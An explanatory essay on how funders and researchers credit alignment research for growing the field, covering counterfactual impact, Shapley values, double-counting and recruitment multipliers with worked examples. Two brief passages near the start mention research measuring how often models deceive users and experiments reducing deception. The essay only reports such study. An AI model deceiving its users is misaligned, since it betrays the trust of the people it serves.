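# Crediting Alignment Research for Its Effects on the Growth of the Field

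## What it means to credit research for the growth of a field

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) act in line with human values. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the modern field grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Much of the work is now experimental. Researchers measure how often a model deceives its users, for example, or trace which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Alignment belongs to the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy work and protection against misuse.

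An alignment result can do good in two ways. The company that trains a model may use the result to make the model safer. The result may also lead a student to choose alignment research over a career in finance, or a foundation to fund more research like it. Anyone valuing the result has to decide how much of the student's later work and the foundation's money to credit to it. That is difficult because the student probably had other influences and might have joined the field a year later without seeing the paper.

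### Who makes the estimates

Funders have the clearest reason to try to assign this credit. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal describes two surveys run in 2020 and 2023 by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where she works on capacity-building, which means bringing more people into the field. The surveys asked people in or near the field what had shaped their careers, partly to evaluate the funder's own grants.

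Such estimates change what a funder does. Claire Zabel, in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), describes a team that tried to get more people working on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI. The team's research suggested that past grants were mostly bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate, so it spent less time vetting opportunities and more time creating new ones.

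Organizations that train or employ researchers make their own estimates. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, tracks where its alumni later work.

Researchers face the same problem when they choose a topic. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Some are about using the tools, for example to check a trained model for deception before release. Others are about influencing people, since a real example of a model pursuing the wrong goal would make it easier to convince sceptics and might get more researchers to work on the problem. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind now advises starting a focused project from a "theory of change", a stated chain of steps from the research to the good outcome. Nanda's talk on this shift,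 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes judging progress by tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

### Direct and indirect effects

A research result has a direct effect when someone uses it to make AI systems safer, and an indirect effect when it draws people, money or credibility to the field. One paper can have both. In a recent experiment at Anthropic, AI agents searched for ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception. Their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The work would have a direct effect if a developer trained a product with that method and the product deceived people less, and an indirect effect if a graduate student read the paper and applied for a job in alignment.

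Direct effects are hard to measure because alignment is hard to measure. In a list of research directions, Anthropic says its current measurements of alignment in frontier models focus on "relatively surface-level properties". Applicants and dollars are much easier to count, but the number of applicants doesn't show what they will go on to achieve.

Some researchers think a very large share of safety research's effects is indirect. Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). In a public question session that began on April 30, 2021, a participant asked him for the best examples of safety research that had reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and whether technical work helps directly or has mostly "second-order effects". Christiano replied in *AMA* that the two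 are hard to tell apart, and added in a parenthesis that "most work mostly has 'indirect' effects broadly construed".

In the rest of his answer, he thought that no algorithm of that time would run unchanged in a dangerous future system, but that work on those algorithms would speed up the development of later ones and give researchers practice. He then considered which techniques laboratories would use if a sudden jump in computing power pushed existing methods to a risky level. He named training on human feedback and training on inputs chosen to make a model fail, and gave interpretability a modest chance of catching a serious problem. He also expected the make-up of alignment teams and the governance of laboratories to matter a good deal, but found these harder to trace to safety research.

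Christiano therefore uses "indirect" more broadly than it is defined above. A technique that improves a later technique still acts through its content, so its effect counts as direct once somebody uses the later one. The remark therefore does not show that most of the value of alignment research lies in recruitment, money or reputation. Christiano also made it before ChatGPT was released. Companies have since used training on human feedback to build their main products, so some of the influence he described has become direct use.

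In 2026, a commenter on Bergal's essay made the much stronger claim that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake. The commenter gave no measurements, and other participants disagreed.

### People, money and credibility

Research draws people into a field in stages. Someone reads a paper or an essay, decides that the problem is real, looks for a course or a mentor, and eventually takes a job. Nanda's path, as told to Bergal, had many more steps. It began at 14 with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and continued through a summer programme, a student group at Cambridge, a call with a careers adviser and a year of internships. Nanda also nearly accepted a job in finance. Nanda found that interpretability was the right fit only after joining Anthropic and working under the researcher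 Chris Olah, and from then on there was little doubt about staying in the field. In this case, a line of research did more to keep and place a recruit than to attract one. Bergal picked the stories by hand, so they illustrate how the process can go but are weak evidence of how often it goes that way.

Zabel suggests several reasons why good research draws people into a field. A conceptual insight can open up smaller, better-defined questions that newcomers can answer. A new organization creates jobs for people who are ready to contribute but not to start an organization themselves. People who see progress also become convinced "at a gut level" that more is possible, and they see a team they might like to join.

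The same pull can draw people to the wrong topic. The usual example is interpretability, which needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. Many junior researchers start there, and some people in the field consider it over-subscribed, as *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* notes. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) grants that the topic is "very successful for recruiting new technical people" but argues that most of them would do more good elsewhere. One reply was that junior researchers can be productive in hardly any other topic. In a later comment on the essay, its author called some of its claims incorrect and judged progress in interpretability more feasible, but stood by its view of the field's priorities. Whether the recruitment did harm thus depends on the direct value of interpretability research, and opinion on that has changed within a few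 years.

Research attracts money when a funder sees a result, concludes that more work would be worthwhile, and makes a grant. The grant pays salaries and can also reassure a hesitant applicant. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organization Apollo Research, told Bergal that personal grants removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible.

A funder may even value a project mainly for the people it will attract. Zabel states in a footnote that the Open Philanthropy team sometimes supported projects that "aren't directly aimed at these priorities", often because their value for movement-building was high enough to justify the grant. The funder's motive could then differ from that of the people doing the work. The footnote is weak evidence that the team paid for alignment research on these grounds, because it names no projects and "these priorities" could refer either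 to recruiting or to the long-term problems themselves. Zabel is clearer about the principle in the main text, writing that "object-level" work, meaning work on the problem itself, can recruit people as well as recruitment programmes do. In a reply to a reader, Zabel wondered whether the community was putting too much into recruitment programmes, perhaps because people overlook how well object-level work recruits.

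Funding can also distort which projects get chosen, through what Zabel calls measurability bias. Grantmakers earn status by reporting impressive figures, so they may favour projects that reach a great many people or involve famous ones. Zabel feared that this would crowd out closer work with a few exceptional people and might lead the team into projects that did net harm.

Credibility is the least tangible of the three. When a respected person or institution takes up a subject, it becomes easier for a university to hire in it, for a company to start a team, or for an official to raise it in a meeting. Transformer credits a handful of established academics with bringing alignment to mainstream machine learning, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a paper in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. The subject now reaches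 readers in Washington as well. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the foreign-policy institute CSIS, presents case studies of misaligned models and cites experiments by Anthropic. That is a sign of attention, but not evidence of whether any official decided differently as a result.

A good reputation can also hide bad practice. The 2023 critique of interpretability objects to "safety washing", in which safety research at large companies helps legitimize their race to build more powerful systems. It also warns that attractive results can give people a false sense of control.

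The largest possible harm is that interest in AI risk helped to start the AI race. A commenter on Bergal's essay pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, founded as a result of earlier efforts to draw people to the subject. The commenter thought that counting these companies would probably make those efforts strongly net negative. Others replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everyone now working on catastrophic risk. This reply does not settle whether the total effect is positive or negative, but it rests on the sound rule that an estimate that includes benefits several steps downstream must also include harms equally far downstream.

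### Four basic terms

Counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the contributor. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that being around people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety had perhaps sped her up by six months. If so, the counterfactual impact those people had by speeding her up is about half a year of her work, not her whole career.

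Displacement occurs when the people or money that a project brings in come out of other useful work, or would have arrived anyway. If a public-health doctor retrains as an AI policy researcher, for example, public health loses a worker. A commenter on Bergal's essay raised this objection, having met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressed to work on AI regardless of their experience. Another participant replied that two doctors with public-health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Both may be right, but an estimate that counts only the doctor's new work leaves out the loss to public health.

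Double-counting means adding up claims by several contributors so that the total exceeds the value produced. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, told Bergal that a community of like-minded students was "probably necessary", that an internship was necessary, and that one conversation in a hot tub was probably decisive for getting the job. All three claims can be true, because several things can each be necessary for the same outcome, but crediting each with the whole career counts that career three times. Methods such as the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's added value over every possible order of arrival, are designed to avoid this. Money can also be double-counted. Zabel notes that when Open Philanthropy funds another grantmaker, both may report the same dollars as money moved.

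Legibility is how easily outsiders such as funders, executives and officials can understand a problem or a result. A chatbot that gives instructions for making a weapon is a legible problem, because an executive needs no training to see what is wrong. Wei Dai observes in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that problems obscure to leaders are likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected. People must notice a result before it can draw them in, so legible work will tend to have larger indirect effects.

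### Credit for the past and money for the future

Deciding who deserves credit for a field's growth is easily confused with deciding what a funder should pay for next. Assigning credit means dividing the value of past work among the people who produced it, while a funding decision depends on the difference the next grant would make. The paper that opened a subfield may deserve a great deal of credit, even if the twentieth paper in the same style would attract nobody new.

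A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* argued that a high opinion of MATS graduates does not by itself show that the programme should get more money, because the marginal graduate, the one whom extra funding would add, is worse than the median. Most participants had also spent dozens to hundreds of hours on existing reading or were already involved with other institutions, and somebody had to pay for both. The commenter thought that MATS probably should get more funding anyway, but on other grounds.

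Earlier work can deserve part of the credit for a later solution even when it solved nothing itself. One participant in the discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* found it reasonable to assign part of the value of a solved problem to the work that had built up the surrounding field. The participant also suggested separating past contributions from expected future ones.

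Circumstances may also change between the period studied and the decision it informs. Bergal warns that the 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Newcomers now more often discover the field directly. The value of a recruit may also be changing, since AI agents have begun to do alignment research. One commenter guessed that half of those who start in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another participant replied that many newcomers do useful work within a year, so most recruitment would be worthwhile even if little time remains.

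## How theory divides credit among several contributors

Three influences could each be given full credit for Adam Kaufman's career. Game theorists have worked on problems like this since the 1950s. Their standard method starts with a list of the contributors and a value for every possible group of them.

N is the full list of contributors, and v(S) is what a group S would have produced if only its members had acted. For example, a paper and a training programme might together bring in a recruit who would not have come for either alone. If the recruit will do 10 research-years of alignment work (a research-year is one year of work by one researcher) and would otherwise do none, then v is 10 for the pair and 0 for each by itself.

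### The two formulas

For a contributor i, counterfactual impact is the difference between two values of v:

counterfactual impact of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

A forum post from May 2018, *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, warns against calculating a contributor's impact by removing that contributor and assuming that everybody else would have behaved exactly as they did. The calculation should account for what the others would have done without the contributor. In the post's example, a charity puts $1 million into bednets, and a government aid department would have put in $500,000 if the charity had stayed out. The charity's impact is then its own $1 million, minus that $500,000, plus whatever good the department did with the money it saved. The same correction applies to a funder who pays a recruit's stipend if another funder was ready to pay it.

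The Shapley value uses more of the information in v, because it averages what a contributor adds over every order of arrival. With n contributors, the formula is:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of members in S, and an exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all the smaller positive ones, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 (and 0! is 1). The right-hand bracket is what i adds to the group S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three contributors, that fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each group S made up of one other contributor, and 1/3 when S contains both others.

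The arrival orders are imaginary. Averaging over them keeps an accident of timing from deciding who gets the credit.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined the Shapley value by four axioms, which only this formula satisfies. The credits add up to the total value. Two contributors who would make the same difference to every group get equal credit, and a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets none. If the same contributors take part in two separate projects, each one's credit for both together is the sum of their credits for each. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because its first axiom also covers contributors who add nothing.

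### One recruit, three cases

**In case (a), all three contributors are necessary.** A paper persuades the recruit, a programme provides training, and a funder pays the stipend. If any one of them is missing, the recruit stays in another field. The value is 10 for all three together and 0 for every smaller group, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10, and the three impacts add up to 30. For the Shapley value, whoever arrives last is credited with all 10. Each contributor is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets an average of 3.33. In their lecture on *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this kind of situation to show why some weighting is unavoidable: when everyone is essential, there isn't enough value to give everyone their full marginal contribution.

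**In case (b), either of two papers is enough.** The recruit read both, but either alone would have brought them into the field. Removing just one paper changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, even though the recruit would not have come without at least one of them. The Shapley calculation gives 10 to whichever paper arrives first and nothing to the other, so each gets 5 when averaged over the two possible orders.

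**Case (c): a programme is necessary, plus either of two papers.** Without the programme there is no recruit, so its counterfactual impact is 10. Each paper's is 0, because the other would have served. The Shapley values come from the six orders:

| Order of arrival | Programme | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, A, B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Programme, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, programme, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
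| B, programme, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, programme | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, programme | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The counterfactual claims in case (c) add up to exactly 10, so an auditor who looked only for totals above 100% would find nothing to correct. Yet the literature as a whole gets no credit, even though it was as necessary as the programme.

When some contributors can substitute for each other, adding more of them shifts credit to the contributor that has no substitute. With m interchangeable papers, the programme gets m/(m + 1) of the value and the papers divide the rest equally. With nine papers, the programme would get 9 of the 10 research-years and each paper would get about 0.11.

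Evaluators will rarely know which case they are in. Suppose the programme and paper A certainly mattered, and there is a 50% chance that paper B would have done as well as A. Because credits add across games, the evaluator can average the credits from the two possibilities. If B was useless, the programme and A get 5 each. If B was a full substitute, the values are those of case (c). The averages are 5.83 for the programme, 3.33 for A and 0.83 for B. Averaging counterfactual impact in the same way gives 10, 5 and 0.

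### Triple counting

Claims like those in case (a) were a concern among effective altruism organizations well before most of the current growth in AI safety. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) compared such claims to World Health Organization estimates from the 1990s, when separate groups each used their own method to estimate deaths from a different disease. A staff member added up the figures for the four biggest causes of death in one poor country and got more than 100% of all deaths there.

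Savoie's main example is a donor who hears about effective giving from one charity, signs pledges with two others and gives $1,000 through a fourth. Suppose each of the four spent $500 on getting that donation. Each can report raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, while the movement has spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie thought the problem extended to people as well as money. The founders of a new health charity had told Savoie's organization, Charity Science, that their charity would not exist without Charity Science's support. Charity Science could claim full credit for the new charity, as could the founders, and the early donors also had a claim.

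Savoie did not propose a formula for dividing the credit. Savoie suggested instead that organizations publish how they calculate their impact, that they all calculate it in a similar way, and that an independent evaluator check the results. Savoie thought independent evaluation was the best solution and the hardest to carry out.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* appeared the next day and argued that large totals are not a sign of error. In its example, Victoria hears about effective giving from one organization, finds good charities through another, and gives them $1 million. All three were necessary, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. The three together also have an impact of $1 million, measured against what would have happened if none of them had acted. Victoria's own impact is measured against a different alternative, in which she is absent but the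 two organizations are still there. No single alternative history corresponds to the sum of the three individual impacts, so it is a mistake to add them. By this argument, all three claims of 10 in case (a) are true, but their total of 30 does not measure any impact.

That reply's logic is right, but it doesn't help Savoie's four charities, because the movement lost $1,000 without any of them having to say anything false. Another commenter on Savoie's post read it mainly as a plea for coordination, and the critic accepted that reading as fair and agreed with the plea.

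It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. A participant from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, said that it rarely claimed credit for more than 30% of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change without its advice, but six months to four years later. Estimates of that kind seldom add up to more than the total. In case (a), if the recruit would have joined a year later without the paper, with the rest of the career unchanged, the paper's counterfactual impact falls from 10 research-years to 1.

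The critic wanted to drop the word "credit". Staff at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had asked advocacy groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change and got answers such as "40%", which the critic could not interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without the group worked better. A similar question is good for interviewing recruits, who can sometimes say whether they would have joined the field later but have no obvious way to divide credit for their joining into percentages.

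### The case for the Shapley value

*Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) argued that people who work in groups should stop trying to maximize their counterfactual impact. The essay opens with an example that a commenter had posted in the 2018 debate. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P produces 15 units of good if both give to it, and nothing if it receives less than $2,000. They can instead give to separate projects, Alice to Q and Bob to R, which produce 10 units each. When both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so P looks better to each of them than the alternative, where their impact would be 10. But P produces only 15 units in total, while Q and R together produce 20. Shapley values lead to the better choice, because they credit each person with 7.5 units for P and 10 for the alternative.

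Redundant contributions provide a separate argument for using the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. If each would have done so without the other, each has a counterfactual impact of 0, whereas the Shapley value gives them half the credit each. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people independently released copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release did all the damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is 0, because the damage would have happened without them. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of it. Counterfactual impact would be a poor way to judge whether alignment research has helped to speed up an AI race, because it assigns blame only to someone without whom the harm would not have happened.

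Case (c) has the same structure as Sempere's example of one job with two qualified applicants, in which the organization that created the job gets two thirds of the value and each applicant gets a sixth. For seven applicants, Sempere mistakenly gives the organization 85.71%, which is its share with six applicants; the correct share is 87.5%.

Defenders of counterfactual impact have a good answer to the story of Alice and Bob, which is that a full calculation of Alice's impact would include her effect on Bob. If she can persuade him to switch, then giving to P leaves the world 5 units worse off. The commenter who devised the example agreed that a perfect calculation would get this right, but doubted that organizations' actual calculations did. The example therefore supports a claim about the mistakes people make when they estimate counterfactuals, but it doesn't undermine the definition of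 counterfactual impact.

Sempere also makes a much stronger claim, that people who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together maximize the total good per dollar. The proof is informal, and a later exchange produced a counterexample.

### Choosing the next grant

That exchange followed David Manheim's defence of the Shapley value in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023). Manheim imagined three teams developing vaccines for the same disease, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team succeeds while the other two fail is 12.5%, so a team that counts only its counterfactual impact will value its work at an eighth of a vaccine. The three teams' figures add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If a vaccine is worth only about three times the minimum return that funders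 require, all three teams might decide not to do the work. The Shapley value gives each team a third of the 87.5%, or 29.2%.

Manheim's broader complaint was that funders who care only about their own counterfactual impact prefer that someone else pay for shared goals and treat other donors' money as something to steer. Manheim called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative situations.

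Several commenters disputed it. Toby Crisford replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If they might not, the figure should be higher, and three teams with the same goal could most simply settle the matter by talking to each other. Crisford then supposed that a success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 with one or two teams, but only 1 with three. After a correction from Vasco Grilo, another commenter, the two agreed that each team's Shapley value with three teams is a third, net of its costs. Because this is positive, three teams that follow the Shapley value would all go ahead, for a total expected gain of 1 instead of 2. Grilo answered that real teams would compare their share with their other options. That helps only if those options are good enough to draw one of the teams away.

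Michael St Jules raised the objection that matters most to a grantmaker. The Shapley values of all the contributors add up to the value of everyone acting together, so a funder who wants to maximize that total can compare totals directly, without calculating shares. A funder who tries to maximize its own share may pay for work that adds nothing. In case (b), for example, if somebody funds a third paper that would have persuaded the same recruit equally well, the total stays at 10, but the third paper gets 3.33 and the credit for each of the first two falls to the same amount. St Jules proposed estimating counterfactuals better and keeping the Shapley value for judging track records or rewarding past work.

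On March 21, 2023, the day after publishing the post, Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool". But Manheim thought that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounted to telling them to get the right answer, and did not help them cooperate.

The objection to shares goes back to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. He rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, that each participant in a joint rescue has saved a fraction of the people, and argued that people should ask instead what difference their own act makes. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) applies this to two people who save two lives together and could have saved nobody alone, and concludes that each should think of their own act as saving two lives. This conclusion depends on the essay's stipulation that each would have acted whatever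 the other did. Alice and Bob's case differs because each is still deciding and can influence the other.

Parfit thought an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the harm would have happened without that act. This principle covers the ten copies of GPT-2 without dividing the effect among them. It also covers case (b), in which neither paper individually made a difference but the two together made a difference of 10.

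A funder most needs to know which decisions are still open. Manheim cited the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that Shapley values belong in cases where the other contributors' decisions are still "live". If Bob has already sent his $1,000 to P, Alice should give to P as well, since that adds 15 and the alternative adds 10. If she compared her half share of 7.5 with 10, she would choose wrongly. A more careful user would treat Bob's gift as fixed and count Alice as the only contributor, which makes her Shapley value the same as her counterfactual impact. Manheim replied that large funders are rarely in Alice's position, because other donors watch what they do and adjust next year's budgets.

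A commenter on Savoie's post described one organization that spends $6 on research and another that spends $6 promoting it. Together they raise $10, which neither could have raised alone. If the research will go ahead regardless, a donor can put $6 into the promotion and get $10. If the researchers will only start once they know that someone will promote their work, the donor's $6 leads to $12 of total spending for a return of $10, so the donor should fund neither. A donor rich enough to fund both should value them as a pair. All three answers rest on counterfactual comparisons that allow more than one organization's behaviour to change, and none requires dividing the credit. That seems the right approach for alignment funders too. For example, the value of a grant to a training programme depends heavily on whether the papers its students will read already exist.

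An evaluator can divide a benefit among its contributors or multiply it by the chance that one of them was decisive, but doing both discounts the benefit twice and is worse than using either method alone. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* makes this mistake, as commenters pointed out, when it argues against sharing credit. In its example, 10 million people vote for the winner of an election whose victory is worth $10 billion, so each voter's share is $1,000. The post multiplies that share by a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, gets a tenth of a cent, and concludes that sharing credit would make voting pointless. An evaluator would make the same mistake with a paper by taking its share of the credit for a recruit and then reducing that share by the chance that the recruit would have come anyway.

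### Benefits that arrive in jumps

Both formulas treat v as known. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, look at cases where v is unknown and the benefits arrive in jumps. They criticise "myopic marginalism", their name for how charity evaluators work in global health and poverty. An evaluator divides a programme's benefits by its cost and predicts that the next dollar will do about as much as past ones. This method suits bednets, because one more net does about as much good as the one before.

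In their first counterexample, a farmer called Mnemosyne has to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. One worker alone moves nothing, so if Mnemosyne judged the next worker by the output of the first, she would never hire anybody. Côté and Steuwer note that the Shapley value gives each of the two workers half the credit. But Mnemosyne needs the value of the pair to decide to hire two people, and she has to know it before she can work out anyone's share.

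Credit for changing a social norm is harder to divide. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China because a family that gave it up alone would have harmed its daughters' chances of marriage. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the practice ended within a generation. Persuading a family before that point did no good by itself and could leave the family worse off, while persuading the last family needed brought the whole benefit. To calculate Shapley values, an evaluator would have to know in advance how many families had to stop. Past campaigns give little guidance because there are few of them and nobody can be sure which are similar enough to compare.

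A research field could grow in the same way, although Côté and Steuwer don't discuss research. Suppose a university will open a doctoral programme in alignment once it has three supervisors, and the programme will produce 30 research-years. The first two appointments produce nothing, and the third appears to produce all 30. A funder who judged by results would stop after two. Each supervisor's Shapley value is 10 research-years, but calculating it requires knowing that the threshold is three. If the threshold is six, three appointments have so far achieved nothing, and each of six supervisors would be credited with 5 research-years.

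Even without thresholds, the Shapley value requires a lot of information. Three contributors can form 8 groups, counting the empty one. Ten can form 1,024, and twenty can form more than a million. Only the value of the group that actually acted can be observed. Estimating one contributor's counterfactual impact requires guessing the value of just one more group. Sempere points out that software can approximate the Shapley value by sampling groups. This saves computing time, but somebody still has to estimate how many research-years each sampled group would have produced.

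Côté and Steuwer allow that such estimates may still be useful, since "even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others". Where the threshold is known, as with the fixed cost of a water treatment plant, ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis works well enough. Where it isn't known, they suggest looking at whether an organization is well run and open about its work, whether it meets its own goals, and whether those goals plausibly lead to the result it wants. They also warn against assuming that a programme is worse because nobody can measure its effects. A measure that consistently misses one kind of benefit can't be used to rank programmes that produce it against programmes that don't.

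### Who goes on the list

Even if the evaluator knows v perfectly, the Shapley value depends on how they divide the world into contributors. Sempere describes an Indian state of 10 million people that spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and a small organization that spends $100,000 on reminders, which raise the rate to 35%. With two contributors, the Shapley value credits the small organization with 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. When Sempere counts the same government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the small organization's credit falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The organization still looks more cost-effective than any of the agencies, but by a much smaller margin.

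The recruits behave in the same way. Cases (a) to (c) leave out the recruit, without whom there would have been no research at all. Adding the recruit to case (a) makes four necessary contributors, with 2.5 research-years each. Case (c) changes as follows:

| How the evaluator lists the contributors in case (c) | Programme | Both papers together | Recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, paper A, paper B | 6.67 | 3.33 | not listed |
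| Programme, the two papers as one literature | 5.00 | 5.00 | not listed |
| Programme, paper A, paper B, recruit | 4.17 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| Programme as two necessary parts (course and mentoring), paper A, paper B | 8.33 | 1.67 | not listed |

The programme's credit ranges from 4.17 to 8.33 research-years for the same recruit and the same history. A programme could get more credit by listing its course and its mentoring separately, and researchers who wrote similar papers could get more by presenting their work as a single body of literature. The programme's counterfactual impact is 10 in every row. Grouping does change the papers' counterfactual impact, from 0 each to 10 when the evaluator treats them as one, but that change reflects a real difference between losing one paper and losing both.

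Manheim acknowledges in a footnote that the Shapley value is unique only after someone has decided whether to allocate credit to groups or individuals, and by what measure to split it. Under the axioms, adding a name that makes no difference leaves everyone else's credit unchanged, but many things are necessary for a research career, including a university, a visa and a first mathematics teacher. If the evaluator in case (a) listed 100 necessary contributors, the paper would get a tenth of a research-year. Similarly, Sempere notes that when four parties are necessary to save a life through charity, the cost per life in Shapley terms is four times the counterfactual cost, and with 100 parties it is 100 times. A field with a detailed recorded history will therefore look less cost-effective than one with a short list of contributors.

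An evaluator can limit how much the choice of contributors distorts the credit by listing them before seeing the results, using the same level of detail for every project, and leaving out anything that would have been present anyway. These rules are conventions, and two careful evaluators could choose different ones. It is also hard to decide where the list should end when recruits bring in others, since credit for the second recruit could be divided among the paper, the programme and the first recruit.

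## How feedback loops complicate the estimate

People who join a field because of a paper go on to write papers of their own, and some of those bring in more people. Good results also attract money and credibility, which lead to new jobs and teams, which draw in recruits who produce more results. In this feedback loop, growth in talent, money or credibility causes further growth in the others. An evaluator who counts only a paper's first recruits will miss some of its effects, but an estimate that includes the later effects depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured well.

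### The multiplier

The reproduction factor, r, is the average number of further recruits that one recruit brings in. Epidemiologists use a similar number to describe how an infection spreads. If r is 0.5, 100 recruits bring in 50 more, who bring in 25 more, and so on. The total number of people per original recruit, including that recruit, is:

M = 1 + r + r² + r³ + ...

Everything after the first 1 is r times the whole series, so M = 1 + rM. For any r below 1, solving this gives the multiplier:

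M = 1/(1 − r)

The multiplier climbs steeply as r approaches 1. It is 2 at r = 0.5, 5 at r = 0.8, 10 at r = 0.9, and 20 at r = 0.95. An evaluator who can only place r between 0.8 and 0.95 is left with a fourfold range for the paper's impact.

To estimate counterfactual impact, r should include only recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Suppose interviews suggest that each researcher has brought in 0.9 others, but two thirds of those would have joined anyway. Then r is 0.3, and the multiplier falls from 10 to 1.4. Counting the same person twice also inflates r. A researcher's papers might inspire 0.3 recruits, and the grants those papers attract might pay for 0.3 recruits. If these are different people, r is 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.5, but r is only 0.3 if they are the same people and needed both the papers and the funding to join.

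The formula also leaves out how long recruitment takes. Suppose each round takes two years. After ten years, nearly all of the expected two people will have arrived if r = 0.5, but only 4.7 of the expected ten will have arrived if r = 0.9.

When r is 1 or more, the series has no finite total. At r = 1, every round adds as many people as the one before, so the total keeps rising. At r = 1.2, one recruit leads to a total of about 10 people after five further rounds, 32 after ten and 225 after twenty, while the formula would give a meaningless −5. The evaluator has to pick a date to stop counting, and that choice can affect the estimate more than anything known about the paper.

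In practice, growth always stops because the field runs out of suitable people, supervisors or money. A new recruit then mostly takes a place somebody else would have filled. So for r above 1, the long-run estimate depends on how large the field can get and how soon it would have reached that size anyway.

The useful period may be short for alignment. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, because AI would do more of it. If a round of recruitment takes two years, that leaves time for one or two rounds.

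### Recruits who would have come later

Suppose a paper brings ten extra people into a field, and that group grows by 20% a year as its members bring in others. After ten years, the group has about 62 members (10 × 1.2¹⁰ = 61.9). If the original ten would otherwise never have joined, the paper has added about 62 people to the field.

If the same ten people would have joined one year later without the paper, the group would have had nine years to grow instead of ten, and would have grown to about 52. The gain at year ten is then about 10 people, or about 5 if the paper brought them in only six months earlier.

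Counting work instead of people gives a larger number but a similar proportion. Over the ten years, the group does about 260 research-years of work if it starts now and 208 if it starts a year later, a difference of 52.

A ceiling on the field's size shrinks the gain further. Suppose the field has 1,100 people and cannot grow beyond 3,000. At 20% a year it reaches 3,000 during the sixth year, with or without the ten, so by year ten the gain is zero. The earlier start still adds about 25 research-years before the field fills up, roughly half of what it adds without a ceiling.

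Growth is more likely to slow gradually than to stop dead. A common model of this is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left. With the same ceiling and a rate of 20% for a nearly empty field, the results are as follows:

| How the field grows | Extra people at year ten if the ten would never have joined | Extra people at year ten if they would have joined a year later |
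|---|---|---|
| 20% a year without limit | 62 | 10 |
| 20% a year until it reaches 3,000 people | 0 | 0 |
| More slowly as it nears 3,000 people | 7 | 0.3 |

Even without a ceiling, the 62 may be far too high, because a field's overall growth rate is usually the wrong rate to compound at. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 20% gains 220 people in a year. If half of them came because of news coverage, existing members brought in only 110, or 10% of the field. At 10% a year, ten extra recruits become 26 after ten years.

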